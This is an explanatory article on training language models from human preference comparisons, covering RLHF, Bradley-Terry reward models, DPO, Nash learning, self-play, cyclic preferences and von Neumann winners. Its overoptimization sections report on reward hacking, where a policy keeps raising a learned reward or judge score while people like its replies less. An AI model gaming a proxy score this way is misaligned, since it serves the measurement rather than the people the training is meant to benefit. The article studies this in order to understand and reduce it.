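# Training language models on preferences without a reward function

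## What does it mean to train a model on preferences without a reward?

Preference training is the stage at which developers adjust a language model to people's judgements of its replies. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers from experts. The judgements are mostly comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. This is easier than grading either reply. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns the comparisons into a numerical score, the reward, and then trains the model to maximize it.

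A second family of methods works from the comparisons themselves and looks for a model whose replies people would prefer to those of any competing model. Two influential versions are the method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) and self-play preference optimization, proposed in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024). Researchers often describe such methods as doing without a reward. The phrase covers several different claims, which are easiest to tell apart once the ordinary method is clear.

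### How comparisons become a reward

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible reply y and samples from these probabilities to produce its reply. Researchers call this probability distribution a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and training the model changes the probabilities. The *reference policy*, written μ, is the model at the start of preference training. It stays fixed, so developers can measure how far the new policy has moved from it.

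RLHF then proceeds in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one reply and returns a single number r(y). Nobody can tell the network what the right number is. The data show only which of two replies a person picked, so the fit needs an assumption that connects numbers to picks. Nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y ≻ y') = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y') − r(y)))

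The symbol ≻ means "preferred to". Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 0.85 gives the reply with the higher reward a 70% chance of winning, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability, so only the gaps matter. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Munos and colleagues liken the result to the Elo ratings of chess players.

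In the second step the policy produces replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the advantages of separating the reward model from the policy's training. Developers can train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning, evaluate it on its own, and then use it to train the policy on replies that no person has compared.

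Maximising the reward alone would push the policy towards whichever reply scores highest, however odd that reply may be. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy, and the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / μ(y))

The sum runs over all replies. It is zero when the two policies agree, grows as π concentrates on replies that μ seldom gives, and is infinite if π ever gives a reply that μ never gives. Suppose μ gives three replies equally often. A policy that gives only two of them, half the time each, has a divergence of log 1.5, about 0.41, and a policy that always gives the same one has a divergence of log 3, about 1.10. RLHF maximises the average reward minus τ times this divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising divergence from μ in this way is called *anchoring*. Zeng,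 Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the exact solution, a policy that assigns each reply y a probability proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). With τ = 0.5, if one reply scores one point higher than another, its odds against the other are about 7.4 times what they are under the reference policy μ.

### Overoptimization

The reward model is estimated from a limited number of comparisons, and training adjusts the language model to produce replies that score well on it. Beyond some point, the score may keep rising while people like the replies less. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking.

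Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of overoptimization. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained proxy reward models on those labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling (drawing n replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score). As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that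 distance. They chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the reference policy. By this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the KL divergence at which the gain stops growing. They derived the upper bound from an idealised model in which the true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. The bound applies to any way of using the comparisons, including methods without a reward model, but it assumes that a true reward exists.

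Optimising against an imperfect reward model does not always make the gold score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is too high by the same constant, the ranking of replies is still correct and optimisation does no damage. Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed noise in the scores makes the true gain smaller than predicted but never reverses it. The gold score falls only if the errors are larger, or of a different kind, among the replies that optimisation favours.

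### Preferences as the target

The alternative starts from a *preference function*, which takes two replies to a prompt and returns P(y≻y'). Munos and colleagues interpret this as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. They require only antisymmetry: P(y≻y') + P(y'≻y) = 1. A reply therefore has probability one half against itself. The probability for one pair doesn't constrain the probabilities for other pairs. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each reply has its own score and the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) explains.

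Training on preferences always involves two preference functions. The *true preference*, P*, is the one that training is meant to serve. The *learned preference*, P̂, belongs to the judge that compares replies during training. The judge can be a person, a preference model fitted to human comparisons, or a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the fitted model would equal P*, the exact share of people who prefer one reply to the other. Real data are limited, and the fit is poorest where comparisons are few. Experimenters seldom have access to P* themselves. In the summarisation experiments of Munos and colleagues, the results table headed 𝒫* reports the judgments of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model.

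In this example, one prompt has three possible replies, a, b and c. Each cell gives the true probability that people prefer the row's reply to the column's. A faulty judge agrees with people on every pair except a and c.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 (judge: 0.2) |
| b | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.4 (judge: 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

People prefer b to a, c to b, and a to c. These preferences are *cyclic*, which can happen in a group even when each member has a consistent ranking, and no reward function can reproduce them. The judge ranks c first, b second and a last. Its only error is to prefer c to a, and that error removes the cycle.

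The preference function extends from replies to policies by averaging. Draw one reply from π and one from π', look up the probability that the first wins, and take the average over all such draws:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y')

With many prompts, the win rate is also an average over prompts. If a policy gives a and b half the time each and its rival always gives c, the policy's true win rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, and the judge would put it at 0.15. Swamy and colleagues use an equivalent scale, 2P − 1, on which a probability of 0.5 becomes 0 and a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.4.

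In the *preference game*, each of two players picks a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that its reply wins. The two payoffs add up to one, so subtracting a half from each makes the game *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that the game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players choose each move a third of the time. Because the preference game treats the players alike, both can play the same policy at equilibrium, and that policy is the training target. According to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), it is guaranteed a win rate of one half against any single rival model, whichever preference function defines the game. The game can also be anchored by reducing each player's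 payoff by τ times the KL divergence of its policy from μ, and Munos and colleagues prove that the anchored game has exactly one equilibrium. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same anchored game to train diffusion models.

### Three things that "no reward" can mean

Training without a reward can mean that a method fits no reward model, that it assumes no reward behind people's choices, or that it gives the optimiser no score for individual replies during training. These claims are independent. Direct Preference Optimization, the best-known method without a reward model, still assumes that a reward lies behind people's choices, an assumption Nash learning was designed to avoid.

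That example is *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO. It runs the exact solution for the anchored policy backwards. If π is the best policy for some reward, then the reward gap between two replies must be

r(y) − r(y') = τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) − τ log(π(y')/μ(y'))

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the recorded comparisons, without reinforcement learning. There is no separate reward model, but a reward can still be computed from the policy's probabilities, as the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", suggests. The paper left open how overoptimization would appear in this setting. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* counts DPO among the methods in which overoptimization persists.

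Identity preference optimization (IPO) also drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that IPO's loss uses the same log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected replies, but penalises the squared difference between that gap and a constant. IPO has the best claim to satisfy all three descriptions. However, Munos and colleagues classify it as optimisation against a fixed opponent. Each reply then has a single number, its win rate against that opponent, so IPO still implicitly uses something very like a reward.

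Nash learning and self-play preference optimization neither fit a reward function nor assume that one exists, but they do use a scalar signal. Swamy and colleagues sample several outputs from the current policy, have the judge compare them in pairs, and set each output's reward to the proportion of comparisons it wins. Munos and colleagues write that the preference signal "serves as a reward" in their algorithm. The policy and an opponent each generate a reply, and the update uses the judge's probability that the policy's reply wins, minus one half and minus the anchoring penalty.

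| Method | Fits a reward model? | Assumes a reward behind the comparisons? | Scores each reply in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | yes | yes | yes, with the learned reward |
| DPO | no | yes | no, the loss is on pairs |
| IPO | no | no | no, the loss is on pairs |
| Nash learning | no | no | yes, with a win probability |
| Self-play preference optimization | no | no | yes, with a win rate |

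Unlike a learned reward, a win rate depends on the opponent. If the opponent gives a, b and c equally often, people's preferences produce win rates of 0.60 for c and 0.47 for a, so c looks better. If the opponent always gives c, the order flips, with 0.60 for a and 0.50 for c. This could not happen under a Bradley-Terry reward, because a reply with a higher reward is more likely to win against every opponent.

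However, the judge computes the win rate, and the judge may be wrong. Munos and colleagues suggested that optimising preferences directly could avoid reward hacking, but *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes general preference models as still vulnerable to it. The three replies show how this can happen. Suppose self-play has already made c the usual answer. People's preferences would now give a the highest win rate, and training would shift some probability back to a. But the faulty judge scores a at only 0.2 against c, so the policy keeps answering c, although six in ten people prefer a.

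## When can no reward function reproduce a set of preferences?

People's preferences in the three-reply example form a cycle, so no reward function can reproduce them, because a reward function can express only preferences that put the replies in order. A reward function can also fail when the preferences contain no cycle, because training uses it to compare whole policies as well as single replies.

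### Three consistent people and one cycle

Munos and colleagues show how a cycle can arise among three people who each rank three replies consistently. With the replies named a, b and c, the rankings are:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | c | b | a |
| Annotator 2 | b | a | c |
| Annotator 3 | a | c | b |

Annotators 1 and 2 prefer b to a, annotators 1 and 3 prefer c to b, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer a to c. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, so the majority preferences form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox.

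A reward that matched these majorities would need r(b) > r(a), r(c) > r(b) and r(a) > r(c). The first two inequalities give r(c) > r(a), which contradicts the third. The same contradiction arises under any rule, including Bradley-Terry, in which the reply with the higher score wins more than half the time. Developers can still fit a Bradley-Terry model to these annotators' choices. If they sample the three replies equally often, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

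A group of consistent people can produce a cycle only up to a certain strength. Anyone with a ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "b beats a", "c beats b" and "a beats c", so the shares of people who agree with each statement add up to at most 2. The three annotators reach that limit exactly. In the running example the shares are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, which add up to 2.2, so no mixture of consistent people could produce them. If each person always answers the same way, at least a fifth of the people must have circular preferences.

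Kenneth May, an American mathematician, described a real group of this kind in 1954. He asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Thirty-nine preferred the first to the second, 57 the second to the third, and 33 the third to the first. As shares of the 62 students, these add up to 2.08, and 17 of the students did choose in a circle.

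### What a reward over policies requires

If preferences over a finite set of replies are complete (they cover every pair) and transitive, some reward function puts the replies in the same order, as Zeng and colleagues note. RLHF needs more than this, because it ranks whole policies by their average reward. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when an average of scores can represent preferences over probability distributions. Applied to policies, their four axioms are:

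- *Completeness*: of any two policies, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if π is at least as good as π', and π' at least as good as π'', then π is at least as good as π''.
- *Independence*: mixing two policies with the same third policy, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better.
- *Continuity*: if π' ranks between π and π'', some mixture of π and π'' is exactly as good as π'.

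Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each reply can be given a score such that the preferred policy always has the higher average score.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that acts in many steps and collects a reward at each one. Given the four axioms, one can always define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the score of the history so far, but that reward may depend on everything that came before. The paper proves that the reward can depend on the latest step alone if and only if a fifth axiom also holds. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a similar result with an additivity axiom. Only the first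 four axioms matter when one score covers a whole reply, but the fifth becomes relevant if developers want a separate reward for each turn of a conversation.

Completeness assumes that people can compare any two things, but someone asked to weigh justice against mercy may have no preference at all, which Bowling and colleagues distinguish from being indifferent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode only goals without such incomparable values. Comparison data can easily hide this problem. In one of the datasets that Chawla and colleagues use, people could answer that neither of two jokes was funnier, but the researchers dropped those answers before building their preference matrix.

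Majority preference between policies can be intransitive even when everyone ranks the replies the same way. Munos and colleagues borrow an example from a dice puzzle. Nine replies are numbered 1 to 9, and everyone prefers the higher-numbered reply in any pair. The first policy draws equally from replies 2, 4 and 9, the second from 1, 6 and 8, and the third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five.

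In the 1980s, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory that allows for this. His *skew-symmetric bilinear utility* assigns a number φ(y, y') to each pair of replies, with φ(y, y') = −φ(y', y). Like the preference function, φ extends to policies by averaging, and the first policy is better if the average is positive. Fishburn kept continuity, dropped transitivity and replaced independence with weaker conditions. The theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern is the special case φ(y, y') = u(y) − u(y'), where u scores single replies. The preference function fits Fishburn's form with φ(y, y') = P(y≻y') − ½, so a policy is better in his sense exactly when it wins more than half the time.

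### Two failures without a cycle

Win rates and average scores therefore rank all policies alike only if P(y≻y') = ½ + u(y) − u(y'). The Bradley-Terry formula breaks this condition because its curve flattens out near 0 and 1, so the two rankings can disagree even when the formula describes people's choices perfectly. Munos and colleagues construct a case with a weak reply that scores 0, a middling reply that scores log 2 (0.69) and a strong reply that scores log 9 (2.20). A policy may give the middling reply as often as it likes, but it must give the weak reply twice as often as the strong one. A policy that never gives the middling reply averages 0.73, and one that always gives it averages 0.69. Yet the second policy wins 50/99 of its comparisons with the first, slightly more than half.

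The margin here is tiny, but it can grow, because scores have no upper limit while a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose the middling reply scores 1.5, so that it beats the weak one 82% of the time. It then wins at least 54% of comparisons with the two-to-one gamble, however high the strong reply scores. The two measures disagree only when the policy is restricted, since a policy free to give any reply would always give the strong one, which is best by both. Developers nearly always anchor, and Munos and colleagues point out that anchoring can act as a softer version of this restriction.

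The scores also depend on which replies the developers sampled for comparison. Munos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and the freedom to give each reply any score, a fitted Bradley-Terry model reproduces each reply's average win rate against the sampled replies, but not necessarily the win rate for any particular pair. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fitted reward therefore ranks replies by this average win rate, which voting theorists call the *Borda score*. If the Bradley-Terry model does not describe the preferences exactly, changing the mix of sampled replies can change the gaps between rewards, and sometimes their order.

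In the running example, the faulty judge's preferences have no cycle, but they do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. If c beats b 90% of the time and b beats a 70% of the time, the model implies that c beats a about 95% of the time, but the judge prefers c to a only 80% of the time.

| Share of a, b and c among sampled replies | Reward order fitted to people | Reward order fitted to the judge |
|---|---|---|
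| one third each | c, a, b | c, b, a |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | b, c, a | c, b, a |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | a, c, b | c, a, b |

When the data come from people, any of the three replies can come first. With the judge, c always comes first, but a overtakes b in the last row even though the judge prefers b to a. Most comparisons in that row are against c, and a loses to c by a smaller margin than b does.

Halpern and colleagues explain that language models normally sample unevenly because they tend to produce many paraphrases of a few answers. The number of near-copies of one answer can therefore shift the scores of all the others. In the last row of the table, for instance, a ranks first because there are many replies like c. Developers often also replace the share of votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The fitted reward then ranks replies by how many pairwise majority votes they win, and in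 a three-way cycle every reply wins one.

A preference model fitted to unlimited data would not depend on how the pairs were sampled, because it learns each pair's probability separately. Munos and colleagues expect this to help when alternating between training and collecting new comparisons, since developers would have to refit a reward model each time the policy's replies changed.

### Do people and language models have cyclic preferences?

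The classic evidence that one person's preferences can run in a circle comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments. In one, people chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles, whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Some people took the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose chances looked nearly the same, but took the better chance when comparing the two extremes. Tversky had chosen his eight participants from eighteen after a preliminary session, so the experiment is a poor guide to how common circular preferences are.

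Later critics doubted that intransitive preferences were common even among the eight. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity for only one participant. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued that a person might always have a consistent ranking but change it between occasions, so that their repeated choices could form a cycle, as the three annotators' choices do. They tested whether the three shares added up to more than 2, the limit described above, and found little evidence that they did.

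Chawla and colleagues propose a similar explanation for language models. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each: choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair of items repeatedly, with four wordings of the instructions and both orders of the items. The choices of GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, formed a clear cycle. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

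Their main test looks for something broader than cycles. Suppose each item has one fixed score, and a model adds independent random noise to both scores before picking the higher. (If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula.) Then if c usually beats b and b usually beats a, c must beat a at least as often as c beats b and at least as often as b beats a. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of this and compared the result with 1,000 simulated datasets in which a single ranking held. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases, and it remained when they held the wording and order fixed. The average excess varied widely. It was about 9 percentage points for moral dilemmas with OLMo 3 7B and 0.02 points for city populations with Qwen 3.6 35B. The faulty judge in the running example has a shortfall without a cycle,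 because c beats b 90% of the time and a only 80%.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, in which each comparison uses one ranking drawn at random. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking. People's answers to the moral dilemmas separated into one ranking with 59% of the weight, which mostly favored sparing children and pregnant women, another with 26%, which favored sparing doctors and executives, and a small remainder. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit put essentially all the weight on one ranking. They also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

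The results on factual tasks matter for training because language models often serve as judges. Cities have a true order by population, but no single ranking reproduced the models' choices. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the main one put it 41st. A judge can therefore produce inconsistent preferences even when a true ranking exists.

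### Could a single score be good enough?

Sceptics can reasonably argue that apparent cycles in ordinary training data are mostly noise. Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, and single labels can easily form cycles by chance. If people are equally divided on all three pairs, one label on each pair produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, with b beating a 70% of the time and c beating b 70% of the time, single labels form a cycle about 15% of the time. Repeated labels can distinguish real cycles from noise, but they are expensive. In the running example, the cycle depends on 60% of people preferring a to c, and even with 100 labels on that pair, a 60–40 split is only two standard errors from an even one.

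Even when preferences don't fit a single ranking, the mismatch may be small enough to ignore. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) split preferences into a part that comes from scores and a circular part, and trained a model to represent both. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, their 2-billion-parameter model, for example, gained 1.23% over simpler preference models. They report larger gains for the language models they went on to train, but they also changed the training algorithm, so it is hard to attribute those gains to the circular part alone.

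One answer to the sceptic is that, under a simple model of how people's rankings vary, a cycle becomes nearly certain when there are very many possible replies. Another is that predicting labels well is a weaker test than training a good policy. Halpern and colleagues warn that optimisation can turn a small error in the reward into a large shift in the model's outputs. If developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to people's preferences in the running example, sampling the replies equally, c scores about 0.55 higher than a, although 60% of people prefer a. Training on that reward triples the odds of c against a when the anchoring strength τ is 0.5, and multiplies them by more than 50,000 when τ is 0.05.

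## Which policy should count as best when preferences run in a circle?

In the running example, b beats a 70% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 60% of the time, so any policy that always gives the same reply loses to some rival more than half the time. But a policy can mix its replies, and for any set of preferences there is a mixture that no rival beats more than half the time.

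### The von Neumann winner

One way to compare policies is by their worst case. For each policy π, find the rival π' that holds it to its lowest win rate. A *von Neumann winner* is a policy for which that lowest rate is as high as possible:

max over π of [ min over π' of P(π ≻ π') ]

Finding a policy's lowest win rate only requires checking rivals that always give the same reply. The policy's win rate against a rival that mixes replies is an average of its win rates against each of those replies, and an average is never lower than its smallest term.

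Game theorists call this highest possible worst case the *value* of the game, and in the preference game it is always one half. Let v be this value, the highest win rate a player can guarantee. The rival can also guarantee v because it has the same policies, which leaves the player with at most 1 − v. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest win rate a player can guarantee equals the lowest a rival can hold it to. So v = 1 − v, and v is one half. The argument uses only antisymmetry and a finite set of replies, and a limit on reply length makes the set finite.

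Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues named the policy in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015). In a dueling bandit problem, a learner tries to find the best option by repeatedly picking two and seeing which one wins. A search engine does this when it blends two rankings of the same results and records which ranking's links people click. Most earlier work had assumed a *Condorcet winner*, a single option that beats every other, and Dudík and colleagues wanted a target that exists even without one.

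When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner. Any other policy ties with it when both give the same reply and loses more often than not when they differ, so that policy's win rate against the Condorcet winner is below one half. If a reward explains people's choices, the reply with the highest reward beats all the others, and a policy that can give any reply should always give that one. Nash learning and RLHF then have the same target, apart from anchoring.

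Dudík and colleagues also apply the idea to whole policies, averaging win rates over situations. This matters if a model cannot adapt fully to each prompt. Suppose a model must use one of three styles for everything, and there are three equally common prompts. People agree on how to rank the styles for each prompt, and the three rankings match those of the three annotators in the previous section. Each style then loses to another on two prompts out of three, so the von Neumann winner mixes the styles. If the model could vary its style by prompt, it would use the favourite on each one.

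A developer does not have to store several models to get a mixture, because a weighted average of policies is itself a policy, as Swamy and colleagues point out. They assume that the available policies include all such averages, which may not be true for a network of fixed size.

### Solving the three-reply example

The winner gives replies a, b and c with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. No reply beats both others, so the winner must give more than one. It cannot give exactly two, because one of them beats the other, and a rival that always gave that reply would win more than half the time. The winner therefore gives all three.

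Its win rate against each reply must then be exactly one half. The winner scores one half against itself, and that score is the average of its win rates against a, b and c. None of the three is below one half, so none can be above it either. Subtracting one half from every probability in the matrix gives three equations:

- Against a: 0.2 p_b − 0.1 p_c = 0, so p_c = 2 p_b.
- Against b: 0.4 p_c − 0.2 p_a = 0, so p_a = 2 p_c.
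- Against c: 0.1 p_a − 0.4 p_b = 0, so p_a = 4 p_b.

The probabilities must add up to one, which gives p_a = 4/7, p_b = 1/7 and p_c = 2/7. The win rates confirm it:

| Rival always gives | Winner's win rate |
|---|---|
| a | 4/7 × 0.5 + 1/7 × 0.7 + 2/7 × 0.4 = 0.5 |
| b | 4/7 × 0.3 + 1/7 × 0.5 + 2/7 × 0.9 = 0.5 |
| c | 4/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 + 2/7 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

In a three-way cycle, each reply's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. The largest share goes to a, because c beats b by the largest margin. Only b beats a, and b loses to c so heavily that a rival can use it only rarely.

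The faulty judge prefers c to both other replies, so c always wins the judge's game. A policy's exploitability is the gap between its worst win rate and one half. A later section uses exploitability to test how useful the guarantee is when the judge is wrong.

### Older names and rival rules

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the same solution in 1965 as a way to combine voters' rankings. Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984, and voting theorists now call it a *maximal lottery*. Dudík and colleagues reached it through work in machine learning in 2015. Swamy and colleagues call it the minimax winner, but in voting theory "minimax" usually refers to the Simpson–Kramer rule, which picks the single option whose worst defeat is narrowest. In the running example, that option is c, which loses only to a, by 60 to 40.

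Two other rules also extend the idea of a Condorcet winner. The *Copeland winner* is the reply that wins the most pairwise majority votes, and the *Borda winner* is the reply with the highest Borda score. A fitted Bradley-Terry reward puts one or the other first, depending on whether developers keep the vote shares or only the majority labels. Dudík and colleagues object that adding identical copies of an option can change both. Here is what happens if the sample contains six identical copies of c instead of one:

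| Rule | One copy of each reply | Six copies of c |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | no winner | no winner |
| Copeland | three-way tie | a |
| Borda | c | a |
| Von Neumann | a 4/7, b 1/7, c 2/7 | a 4/7, b 1/7, copies of c share 2/7 |

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only random rule that meets two requirements, and that no rule without randomness meets both. *Population-consistency* requires that if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. *Composition-consistency* requires that adding variants of one option doesn't change the probabilities of the others, and that the variants divide their option's probability as they would if they were the only options. Population-consistency is useful for developers who merge preference datasets, as Swamy and colleagues note.

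Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, checked whether trained models behave as the theory predicts. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name its favourite colour out of red, blue and green. They then sampled 2,048 comparisons from an invented population and trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with self-play preference optimization.

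In the first population, two people in five ranked red over green over blue, and three ranked blue over red over green. Blue beats each of the other colours three votes to two, but red has the higher Borda score, 7 against 6. The RLHF model answered red almost every time, and the self-play model answered blue. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed green, which nobody had ranked first, the RLHF model switched to blue. In a third population, preferences formed a symmetrical cycle. There, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green.

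These are toy experiments with one-word answers, and the researchers chose the preferences so that the two methods would give different results. They show that self-play can reach the von Neumann winner in practice, but they give little evidence about how often the two targets differ on ordinary prompts, or by how much.

### Small changes in the population

The RLHF model's choice of green was arbitrary. All three colours had the same true score, so noise in training determined which one ranked highest. A small change in the population can affect the outcome just as much.

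Suppose that Munos and colleagues' three annotators from the previous section represent three types of people, whose favourites are c, b and a respectively, and that 34% of people are type 1 and 33% are each of the other types. Averaged over comparisons with the other two replies, c wins 50.5% of the time, b 50% and a 49.5%, so a model that maximises a fitted reward always answers c. If one person in a hundred changes from type 1 to type 2, b comes first and the model always answers b.

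The von Neumann winner barely changes. With these rankings, its probability for a is one minus twice the share of type 2, and the same formula gives the probabilities for b and c from the shares of types 1 and 3, respectively. The change of one person in a hundred moves the mixture from 34% a, 32% b and 34% c to 32% a, 34% b and 34% c. Anchoring also makes the reward-trained policy change gradually, since the policy then depends smoothly on the reward, but it does so by keeping the model close to its starting point.

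However, the von Neumann winner also jumps when a majority changes sides. In the running example, if the share of people who prefer a to c falls from 60% to 51%, the winner gives a about 66% of the time, c 33% and b 2%. If the share falls to 49%, c beats everything else and the winner never gives a. The faulty judge's error is a larger version of the same change.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that this sensitivity matters when people use the method to compare finished models. They took votes from LMArena, where people choose between two models' answers, and grouped them by the language of the prompt. On the pooled votes, the maximal lottery put all its weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse in some languages than its overall record suggested. Their alternative, which maximises the lowest win rate over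 a range of plausible populations, spread the weight over four models.

### How often would the winner be a mixture?

If most prompts have a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner rarely needs to mix replies. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely a prompt is to have a Condorcet winner when each labeller ranks all the possible replies independently and at random. With at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the replies approaches one exponentially fast as the number of replies grows.

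A cycle among bad replies doesn't change the winner, though. Liu and colleagues prove that the von Neumann winner is a mixture exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a reply that beats all the others, and that, without ties, the mixture contains at least three replies. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists also falls to zero as the number of replies n grows, but more slowly. With three labellers it shrinks roughly like 1/√n, so four times as many replies roughly halve it. With an even number of labellers it shrinks roughly like 1/n.

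Estimates of how often cycles occur depend heavily on the assumption that rankings are random. Brandl and colleagues call the version in which every ranking is equally likely highly unrealistic, and they cite a review of 37 empirical studies of voting, which concluded that cycles are probably not widespread. They also cite simulations with 15 voters whose preferences follow a spatial model common in political science. In these, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50.

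Language models can produce far more than 50 replies, which favours Liu and colleagues' conclusion. But many of those replies are paraphrases, and a person who likes one will probably like the others, whereas in independent random rankings each reply is an unrelated option. How often the best replies to real prompts form a cycle still has to be measured, and the rate probably differs between prompts that ask for a fact and those that ask for a joke.

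### Does a mixture represent everyone's preferences?

The von Neumann winner only partly preserves minority preferences, though Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve them. If 70% of people prefer one of two replies, the winner always gives that reply, so the other 30% never get theirs. When preferences form a cycle, the winner mixes replies, but not in proportion to how many people favour each. Suppose 45% of people are of annotator type 1, 45% of type 2 and 10% of type 3. Then c and b are each the favourite of 45%, but the winner gives c 80% of the time and b 10%.

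A different payoff might do better. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, consider games that pay a player Ψ(P) instead of the win probability P, where Ψ can be any function. They prove that the solution is always the Condorcet winner, when one exists, if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) for t above one half and lower than Ψ(½) for t below it. The payoff therefore has to reflect which response the majority prefers, but not the exact size of that majority.

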